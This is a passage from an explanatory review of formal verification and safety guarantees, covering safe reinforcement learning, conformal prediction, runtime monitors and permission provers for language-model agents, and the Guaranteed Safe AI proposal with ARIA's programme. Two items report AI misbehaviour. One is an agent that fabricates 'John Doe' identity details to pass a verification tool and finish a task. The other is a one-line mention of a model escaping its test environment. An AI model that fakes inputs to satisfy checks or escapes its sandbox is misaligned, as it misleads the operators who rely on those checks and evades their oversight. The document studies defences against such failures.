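One can avoid these repeated checks by proving that the learning procedure can output only safe policies. Suppose the corridor robot's correction is u = −kx, and training can change only its strength, k. The robot's next position is (1 − k)x. If k is between 0 and 2, 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so the robot never moves further from the centre line.

A training program can enforce this by resetting k to the nearest allowed value whenever an update takes it outside that range. An update to 2.2 would become 2, and the robot would then swing from one side of the corridor to the other forever. This behavior is safe but useless, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot learns anything worthwhile.

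Real networks have far more parameters, and their safe regions have complicated shapes. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) considered it infeasible to verify a neural network repeatedly during training. Their system, REVEL, alternates between a simple symbolic policy that is quick to verify and a more flexible policy that includes a neural network. Each round improves the flexible policy in safe steps, then converts the result back into a safe symbolic policy. In many tests, REVEL kept exploration safe where Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method for learning under constraints, did not.

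Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, find a safe region for the neural network's parameters. They start with a trained policy that is safe on one task and list every state in which some action could immediately lead to danger. They then search for the largest range around each parameter such that every network within those ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state. They check this with interval bound propagation, using ranges for the weights. During later training, they move any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge.

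The network gives each action a probability, and after training the agent takes the most probable one. Suppose three of four moves are safe. If their combined probability is always above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the agent always chooses a safe move. This condition is stricter than necessary, but the combined probability varies smoothly, so a training program can optimise it.

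The researchers tested the method on Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. After the agent had learned one map, they retrained it on another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. These are averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid:

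| Training | Safe choices near the old holes | Safe journeys on the old map | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old map only | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old map without reducing its reward on the new one, except on an 8-by-8 grid, where the reward dropped slightly. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, all three retraining methods kept the agent safe on every run of the old task, but the two methods other than SafeAdapt still left unsafe choices in states the agent didn't visit.

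The guarantee covers only the old map. The agent also avoided the holes on the new map, but it learned this by ordinary training, with no proof. The method needs a complete list of dangerous states, which is easy to compile for a grid of 16 squares but impossible when the input is a camera image that could show anything.

Anisimov and colleagues argue that shields can hide an agent's loss of safe habits, whereas their method, SafeAdapt, prevents the loss. This is an advantage if the shield might fail or be removed. But SafeAdapt has to restrict what the agent can learn, while a shield can protect an agent however much its parameters change.

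A proof about the learning procedure still relies on the environment model. Suppose a mechanic fits the corridor robot with new wheels that make every correction 1.5 times as strong. A policy with k = 1.8 was safe with the old wheels, but it now moves the robot from x to −1.7x at each step, so the robot hits a wall on the fourth step.

### Statistical guarantees from past data

A proof about a robot among people has to assume some limit on how the people move. If nobody can justify a strict limit, conformal prediction can provide a statistical one.

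Suppose a program predicts the path of each person near the stopping robot. Its makers record 99 encounters and note the largest prediction error in each. They use the 95th smallest of these errors, 0.95 metres, as a safety margin. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than 0.95 metres.

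This works for any prediction program, however complicated or inaccurate, though a bad one will need a wide margin. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the encounters wouldn't change their probabilities. The prediction error should still exceed the margin in about five of every 100 encounters, although this doesn't always cause a collision.

The guarantee can fail badly when the robot's environment changes. Suppose the errors were evenly spread between 0 and 1 metre, and the robot then moves to a busier building where they are all 50 percent larger. The 0.95-metre margin that covered 95 percent of encounters now covers only 0.95/1.5, or 63 percent.

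Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, handle changes that the robot can measure, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce realistic behaviour at different densities. When the density changes, the robot generates data for the new density and recalculates its margins. They report that, in a simulator, the method kept the robot safe under a variety of changes. The margins are only as reliable as the generated data, and they won't adjust to a change that doesn't affect the measured quantity.

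*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) combines a shield with conformal prediction to handle changes that are hard to measure directly. The shield infers hidden properties of the environment and blocks actions that look unsafe after allowing for prediction error. In simulated tests outside the training conditions, it consistently reduced safety violations while the agent performed competitively. Its theoretical guarantee limits the average rate of violations, so individual violations can still occur.

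A change in the agent can also change its environment. If the robot starts leaving more room for people, they may walk less predictably, which makes the recorded errors out of date. The robot then needs a wider margin, which may change people's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Its method calculates how much each policy update could shift people's behaviour and allows for that shift in the next margin.

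Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. Suppose, for example, that the robot widens its margin by 20 centimetres and people's reactions increase the errors by 10. The robot then adds another 10 centimetres, which increases the errors by 5, and so on, until the total increase approaches 40 centimetres. But if each increase in the margin raised the errors by more than the increase itself, the margin would keep growing until the robot had no room to move.

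## Verifying agents built on language models

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in sequence. For example, a customer-service agent might look up an order and then issue a refund. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and enforces its permissions.

Nobody can yet verify the model itself. Leading language models are thousands of times larger than any network in the verification competition. A verifier also needs a defined region of inputs, but an agent accepts any text from a customer, web page or tool. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write the requirement as a formula, and none exists for dealing with a complaint fairly.

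Researchers therefore assume that the model may produce anything, and check what surrounds it:

| What they check | Question | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Can any permitted order of steps break a rule? | Model checking |
| Each tool call | Does this call break a rule now? | Runtime monitor |
| The permissions | Could any permitted request exceed a stated limit? | Constraint solver |
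| The harness | Does the software handle the model's output correctly? | Testing |

### From a refund policy to a blocked call

Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before refunding an order. To write this in logic, an engineer picks events that the harness can observe. Let verified(c) become true when the identity tool confirms customer c, and let refund(c) be true when the agent calls the refund tool for that customer. The rule for every customer is

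¬refund(c) W verified(c)

The operator W ("weak until") means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. An agent that never refunds anyone satisfies the rule, because the rule only forbids refunds before the identity check.

A program can check that an agent verifies each customer before issuing a refund by keeping one yes-or-no value per customer, which starts as "no" and changes to "yes" when the identity tool succeeds. The plan "find the order, issue the refund, verify the customer" fails at its second step because the value is still "no".

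Many designers give their agents a branching flowchart instead of a fixed list of steps. One branch might let returning customers skip the identity check. The checker pairs each step with each possible customer status, "verified" or "unverified", and searches for a reachable pair in which the agent refunds an unverified customer. This is model checking again, and the counterexample is the path through the faulty branch.

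*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that works in a similar way. Of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent broke a rule requiring human approval. The tool took less than a second on flowcharts with up to 5,000 steps.

Most agents, however, choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. The harness has to check every tool call instead. If the model proposes a refund for an unverified customer, the harness blocks the call and returns the reason, and the model can ask the customer for identification. This check is similar to the shields in the previous section, but simpler. It works for any model, even one hijacked by a malicious message, as long as every refund passes through the check.

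Agent-C, another system in the review, uses an SMT solver to steer the model towards tool calls that obey the rules while it is still writing them. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. They attribute the gain in task performance to giving the model a permitted alternative instead of a refusal.

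### When the formula means something else

All these checks depend on the formula matching the policy. A language model asked to translate the refund policy might write "always, if refund then eventually verified", which lets the agent pay before checking the customer's identity. It might also write "always, if verified then eventually refund", which requires the shop to pay everyone who proves their identity. Both formulas are well-formed, so a model checker would accept either.

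According to Dantas and colleagues, language models write syntactically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time. In one study, between 44.4 and 86.1 percent of formulas had the intended meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

The review's most prominent figures come from a different task, translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file gives the starting state and the goal. A conventional planner then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

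In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write problem files for three standard puzzle domains, such as stacking blocks. Many different files can describe the same problem, so the researchers converted each file into a graph of objects and facts. They added every fact that the goal implied, then checked whether relabelling the objects could make two files' graphs identical.

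Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, reached 34.2 percent. A planner given GPT-4o's solvable files would therefore have solved the wrong problem about three-quarters of the time.

These figures may not apply to safety rules. The models date from 2024, and describing a whole arrangement of blocks is a different task from writing one short rule. Zuo and colleagues also found that many errors came from models adding object types that the domain file didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored them.

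In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the translations with feedback. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a file and had up to two chances to repair it. The system accepted a file only if a planner could solve it, the plan passed a validator, and the model, in a second call, judged the file faithful to the description.

On Planetarium problems, 26.7 percent of the final files had the right meaning without a worked example in the prompt, and 41.7 percent did with one. On another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the figures were 84.2 and 71.4 percent respectively, so results depend heavily on the benchmark.

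The model often misjudged whether its own translations were faithful. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, little better than chance. It had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. When they tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the system again often accepted files that didn't match the reference. A mismatch isn't always an error, because some of their comparisons counted only one way of writing each problem as correct.

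A rule as short as the refund policy is easier to check, because an engineer can write a few sequences of events and decide which ones the rule should allow. These tests can expose both mistranslations, since the first wrongly allows a refund followed by an identity check and the second wrongly rejects an identity check with no refund.

### Safe success rate

An agent that refuses every request breaks no rules but does no useful work. Researchers therefore measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. If an agent completes 25 of 100 refund requests but skips the required identity check in 20 of those 25, its ordinary success rate is 25 percent and its safe success rate is 5 percent.

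In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state. The researchers tested two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, alone and with two kinds of verifier.

Each verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal checker. One of the two prompts repeated the company's rules. If the verifier rejected a tool call, the agent received an explanation and could try again. After three rejections the harness ran the last proposal anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of conversations.

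| Model and company | Success, model alone | Safe success, model alone | Success, with rule-based prompt | Safe success, with rule-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, company and design. The exception, at 5.3 percent, was GLM-4-9B at the airline with the more general verifier.

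In the shop, the verifier stopped up to 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals. A high rate for single calls can still leave many tasks unsafe, because one missed violation makes a task unsafe. If an agent makes ten bad proposals and the verifier independently stops each with 94 percent probability, it has a 54 percent chance of stopping them all.

Many of the violations involved invented information. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent called the identity tool with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The tool accepted them, and the agent completed the task.

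The refund rule would have allowed the same trick, because verified(c) becomes true as soon as the identity tool succeeds. This is a requirement gap, since nobody wrote down that the details must come from the customer. Sah and colleagues propose that the harness reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the conversation's records. Ordinary code can do this check reliably, but the check wouldn't stop a customer who supplies someone else's details. None of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared fully addresses the problem.

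The verifier sometimes worked as intended. In one airline conversation, it rejected a flight change because the agent hadn't confirmed the customer's identity. The agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 32 percent of safety rejections at the airline and from none in the shop, but there were only 25 and 3 rejections, respectively.

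The original results don't support one of the review's main claims, that enforcement reduces safe success. In all four rows of the table, safe success was at least as high with the verifier as without it. The agents were already failing without the verifiers, and adding them mostly didn't fix this. The verifiers also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

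Both models are also small by 2026 standards. Agent-C's results with GPT-5, also on airline and retail tasks, suggest that a stronger model with a formal checker can do much better, though the two studies used different measures.

### Predicting violations

Checking only the current call can be too late to prevent a violation. Suppose a household robot must never leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving to collect a parcel doesn't immediately break the rule, but the robot might not return in time.

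*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates this risk. The monitor reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then uses recorded runs to estimate how often one combination of facts leads to another. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe, starting from the current combination. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or prompts it to reconsider.

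They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to predicted danger | Intervene if chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prompt the agent to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

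Prompting the agent cut the share of unsafe runs from 40.63 to 14.07 percent, and the agent still completed about four-fifths as many tasks as before. But at least 38 percent of the prompted runs ended with neither an unsafe event nor a finished task. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task, but when the agent is cooking, leaving a meal unfinished is much better than starting a fire.

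In driving simulations, the monitor provided up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a threshold that raised no false alarms on the safe test runs, but in one scenario the same threshold provided only 0.01 seconds. A stricter threshold extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario, which makes the longer figure almost meaningless.

The predictions also carry no formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculated that a guarantee covering every property their logic can express would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for the household tasks, but they used 30 per task. They argue that the monitor is useful in practice with far less data, and the reduction in unsafe runs supports this for the tasks they tested.

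### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. They rated the evidence Moderate for two claims, Very Low for seven and High for none. A Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

| Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|
| None of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark | Moderate |
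| Models write valid temporal-logic syntax over 90 percent of the time | Moderate |
| 24.8 to 34.2 percent of PDDL translations have the right meaning | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement of temporal rules achieves full compliance in closed domains | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | Very Low |

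Most of the Very Low claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting. Even these ratings are generous, because the reviewers started every claim at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. Only one person selected the studies for the review. Three of the researchers later checked the selection and found that it had missed 11 relevant papers and included three that they all judged off-topic.

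The ratings describe measured effects, not logical guarantees. If the harness correctly blocks every refund before verification, the refund rule holds regardless of the statistics. The uncertainty is about how often real agents still complete their tasks and how often the rules match what people want.

### Proving limits on permissions

Permissions are easier to specify than tasks. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a restricted environment and denies access by default. A separate program, the supervisor, checks the agent's outgoing requests. NVIDIA says the supervisor can let an agent read data while stopping it from writing through the same interface. It also keeps real passwords and keys out of the agent's environment.

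Permissions tend to grow as developers add features, and a mistake in one rule may be hard to spot among dozens. OpenShell includes a policy prover that uses formal logic to check which permissions a policy grants. In general, a constraint solver can do this by searching for a request r that satisfies

New(r) and not Limit(r)

New(r) is true if the changed policy permits request r, and Limit(r) is true if r stays within a boundary the operator has set. The solver looks for a request that makes New(r) true and Limit(r) false. If it finds one, the change grants too much. If it proves that none exists, everything the changed policy permits lies within the boundary.

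For the refund agent, the boundary might allow reading orders, adding notes to them, and refunding up to $100. A developer enables notes by letting the agent write to any address that begins with "/orders/". But refunds go to addresses such as "/orders/17/refund", so the solver returns a $500 refund on order 17 as a counterexample. The developer then restricts the new permission to addresses ending in "/notes". The solver finds no further counterexample, and this result covers every order number and amount.

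Rules that look safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a policy might block write requests to GitHub's web interface but let the program git connect to the same site. Git uploads code through its own protocol, so the agent may still be able to change files that the policy was meant to protect. *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026) proposes a prover that uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for such routes. It checks whether data can leave the restricted environment and whether the agent can write where the policy is meant to allow only reading.

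The proof covers only the permissions as modeled. It assumes that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly and that outside services behave as expected. On a badly designed server, for example, a request to read a page might delete a record. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in permitted services, like the one that let an OpenAI model escape its test environment in July 2026.

An agent can also do harm within its limits, for example by refunding the wrong customer or paying the same customer $100 fifty times. The operator could add a limit on the daily total to the boundary, but the model would then have to record earlier refunds instead of treating each request separately.

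### Testing the harness

A correct rule is useless if the harness fails to apply it. Harnesses can be large programs, and much of their code has to handle whatever text the model produces. For example, the harness may read a tool's name from the model's reply and look it up in a list. If the model names a tool that isn't on the list, code that doesn't handle this case may crash.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined how well developers test the code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. They traced the output through each program and marked every line that used it or whose execution depended on it. They then measured the tests' coverage of those lines. They also made small changes to the code and calculated the mutation score, the share of changes that made at least one test fail.

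| Agent | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 53.18% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 16.91% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 33.60% |

On average, the tests missed two-thirds of the deliberate faults. Results varied widely between projects, and Kimi Code's show that thorough testing is possible. Average line coverage was only slightly higher for whole projects, at 49.48 percent, than for model-dependent code, and average branch coverage was lower, so developers don't seem to neglect model-dependent code in particular.

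Code that decides whether to allow a tool call was generally among the better-tested parts. Xiong and colleagues found larger testing gaps in code that coordinates several agents or handles open-ended values, where the possible inputs are harder to list.

These parts are hard to test because a test must recreate a realistic situation, with the right messages, stored data and order of events. The researchers built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests and gives it explicit descriptions of what each part of the harness requires from the others. It raised line coverage of model-dependent code by 76 percent more than the best competing test generators did.

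Its tests also detected 43 of 250 known bugs from the agents' histories, compared with 2 for the best competitor. On the latest versions of the agents they found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. These results are much stronger evidence than a higher coverage score alone. Still, the tests missed 83 percent of the historical bugs, so a harness can pass them and still be unreliable.

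### Coverage metrics for agents

Code coverage measures how much of the harness's code the tests run, and neuron coverage measures activity inside the model, but neither measures how much of the agent's overall behaviour the tests have explored. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five ratios to measure this, covering the tools the agent has used, the decision paths it has taken, the states it has reached, the boundary cases it has met, and the models it has run on.

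A geometric mean combines the five ratios into one score by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. It penalises neglect of any one dimension more than an ordinary average does, and the score is zero if any ratio is zero. If four ratios are 90 percent and the fifth is 10 percent, the ordinary average is 74 percent and the geometric mean is 58 percent.

The combined number is still hard to interpret. Doubling any ratio raises the score by the same 15 percent, whether a team tests two models instead of one or explores twice as many states. A team could therefore improve its score with whichever tests are easiest to run, even if those tests have little to do with the agent's most dangerous mistakes.

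The ratios also need totals to divide by, and an agent's possible states are much harder to count than its tools. Bhardwaj rejects probabilistic model checking for language-model agents because their state space is effectively infinite. A state coverage ratio therefore has to use a simplified list of states, and its value depends on what the list leaves out. For example, a tester who doesn't record where the customer's details came from would count the John Doe conversation as an ordinary successful verification.

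The same agent may also behave differently each time it runs. One successful test can cover a tool or a path, but by the formula behind the rule of three, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. Bhardwaj's tests allow for this variation by requiring repeated runs and giving a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". With a fixed sample size, detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario.

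Bhardwaj proves that adding tests never lowers coverage, a property that some neuron-based metrics lack. But the main results from 7,605 trial runs are about the cost of testing and the detection of changes in behaviour. They don't show that agents with higher coverage scores have fewer faults, or that raising the score helps testers find more faults. Until someone tests that, the five separate ratios are more useful than the combined score, because a tester can at least see from a low ratio where to look.

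Dantas and colleagues suggest separately reporting the share of an agent's safety requirements that the rule language can express, the safe success rate, and the delay that checking adds. A company would set a minimum share and a maximum delay, then choose the qualifying system with the highest safe success rate. None of the 38 studies reports all three measures consistently enough on the same tasks to allow that comparison.

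## The proposal to prove advanced AI safe against a world model

A shop can easily enforce a refund rule because it can list the few tool calls that matter. Some researchers want proofs about how AI systems far more capable than today's will affect the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who had warned in 2016 how hard it is to model rush-hour traffic.

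A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect everything relevant to safety. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that others can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The proposal is to prove the familiar claim that P meets R in every execution that M allows. The new part is the plan for AI to do most of the work. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes only a short program, so people could accept a proof from an AI they neither understand nor trust.

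Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already argued that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also co-authored the more modest 2024 paper, which allows that there may be other routes to a guarantee and recommends funding this one alongside testing and other research.

### Weaker and stronger forms

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. These are examples from their three scales:

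| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator trained on data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges' impressions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
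| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automatic search that uses the system's internal activity to increase coverage | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Tests guided by internal coverage, such as neuron coverage, are at level 5. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour a finite search leaves unchecked, and no neuron-based metric provides one.

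A system can combine models at different levels. Engineers might have an excellent model of a sensor but only a rough one of the people around it, and the certificate then depends on both.

### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose an AI designs a controller for a national power grid, and the operator wants proof that the controller will never cause a blackout of more than 500 megawatts.

The specification has to define "cause". In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But a controller that never sends a command would meet that requirement, even if it could have prevented a blackout. The operator might therefore count every blackout above 500 megawatts, whatever caused it. Because a bad enough storm can defeat any controller, the operator would then have to accept some risk, say a 1 in 10,000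 chance of such a blackout per year.

The world model has to include the physics of the grid. When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency drops. Suppose the frequency is normally 50 hertz, it drops by 0.2 hertz per second for every 1,000 megawatts lost, and automatic switches start cutting off customers at 48.8 hertz. If the controller can replace the lost power from batteries after three seconds, it can handle any sudden loss below 2,000 megawatts. A loss of 2,500 megawatts would trigger the switches after 2.4 seconds.

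The model also has to put an upper limit on the probability of losing more than 2,000 megawatts at once, which is harder than modeling the physics. That probability depends on storms, equipment faults, cyberattacks and staff mistakes, and on whether the same storm tends to stop several power stations.

One suitable certificate for the verifier is a supermartingale, a function V that gives each state of the grid a number. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every state with a large blackout. From any other state, the average of V over the possible next states is no higher than its current value. The chance of ever reaching a large blackout is then at most the value of V at the start. If the chance were higher, the blackouts alone would push the average of V above its starting value, which contradicts the last condition. A starting value of 0.0001 therefore proves the required limit,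 provided the state includes the date so that blackouts after the first year are not counted.

An AI could train a neural network to serve as V, and a verifier would then check the three conditions. Scale is a serious obstacle. None of the tools in the CLIPPER comparison could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and a national grid has thousands. The usual plan is to prove properties of small parts and combine the results.

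Even a perfect proof does not remove errors in the model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues account for these errors with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts once a minute, a year has 525,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only 59 percent. This figure is pessimistic, because most errors in the model would not cause a blackout. But by this formula, keeping the total allowance for model error to 1 in 10,000 would require an ε of about 1 in 5 billion. By the rule of three, showing from observation alone that ε is that small would take 30,000 years without an error. Confidence in the model would therefore have to come mainly from well-tested physics and cautious limits.

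Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a short period and renewing the certificate. For a single day, the same one-in-a-million error rate gives a guarantee of 99.86 percent. Renewing it 365 times brings the guarantee for the whole year back to 59 percent, unless someone uses each day's data to correct the model.

### The ARIA programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would release only outputs with a safety certificate, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

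ARIA has since changed much of the plan:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects funded, some of them now closed |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2 million for software in which people and AI write and check proofs | Continuing, with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled, and the money moved to tools |
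| Applications | Nine teams in the first round, then a second round on physical systems | First round continuing to its planned end, second round dropped |
| Cybersecurity | Not a separate part | Eight projects with £22 million |

The figures come from several announcements, including the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) for the nine teams, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* for the platform budget, and ARIA's *Funded projects* for the theory projects.

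In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first change. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. He had also expected to reject every application for the money.

Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that the political outlook had also changed, with timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers now less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Teams work in eight-week cycles, according to ARIA's funding page, and a separate team attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

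This is a sensible choice, since software has the most accurate world models and AI has made proofs about it much easier to produce. But it postpones the hardest part of the original proposal. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections over the internet, including those in power grids. Such a firewall could stop an attacker from sending commands to a substation, but verifying it would not prove that the controller's own commands are safe.

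In early December 2026, the main page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme highlighted the results of one project, on supply chains for medicines. The team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models, and identified promising uses, which it was still working with companies to build and test. The page did not describe any AI system running physical infrastructure under a certificate, so the proposal's central claim about the physical world remains untested.

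### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of physical and social systems accurate enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

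Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example an AI that proves, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

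One reader objected that Dickson had attacked the most extreme version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which requires recognising the listed sequences but not simulating a body. This narrow version looks feasible, though it does not cover unlisted pathogens. The paper also proposes the broad version, which is still open to Dickson's objection.

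In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models based on it. Another commenter pointed out that engineers rarely derive those models from fundamental physics. They rely on measurements and build in large margins for effects they can't calculate. An operator could know the equations that govern every atom in a power station and still not know how often it will fail.

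A better reply is to use cautious limits, as in the braking example. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow each person a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. The grid's model would only have to predict how fast total demand can rise, not when people switch on their kettles. Wider limits require more batteries, however.

Proponents also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route to disaster. An AI could also have an accurate model that nobody else can read or check.

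Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since a regulator can then dispute it, but the assumptions could still be false.

### Defining harm

The specification is a separate problem because harm has no complete formal definition. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. A rule against false images would allow the photograph, and a rule against misleading images would have to describe what each viewer already believes.

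Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the grid controller could satisfy a limit of 500 megawatts by cutting off 490 megawatts in the same poor district every evening.

Their main answer is again to choose narrower tasks. Megawatts are easy to measure, and the operator could add a limit on how often any district loses power. Each addition closes one loophole, but someone has to notice the next. Nobody has a comparable list of measurable harms for a general assistant that can advise anyone about anything.

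AI may help here by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Dickson accepted that AI would probably improve theorem proving but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. He predicted that AI would provide major support for this kind of safety work only with the arrival of superintelligence, if at all.

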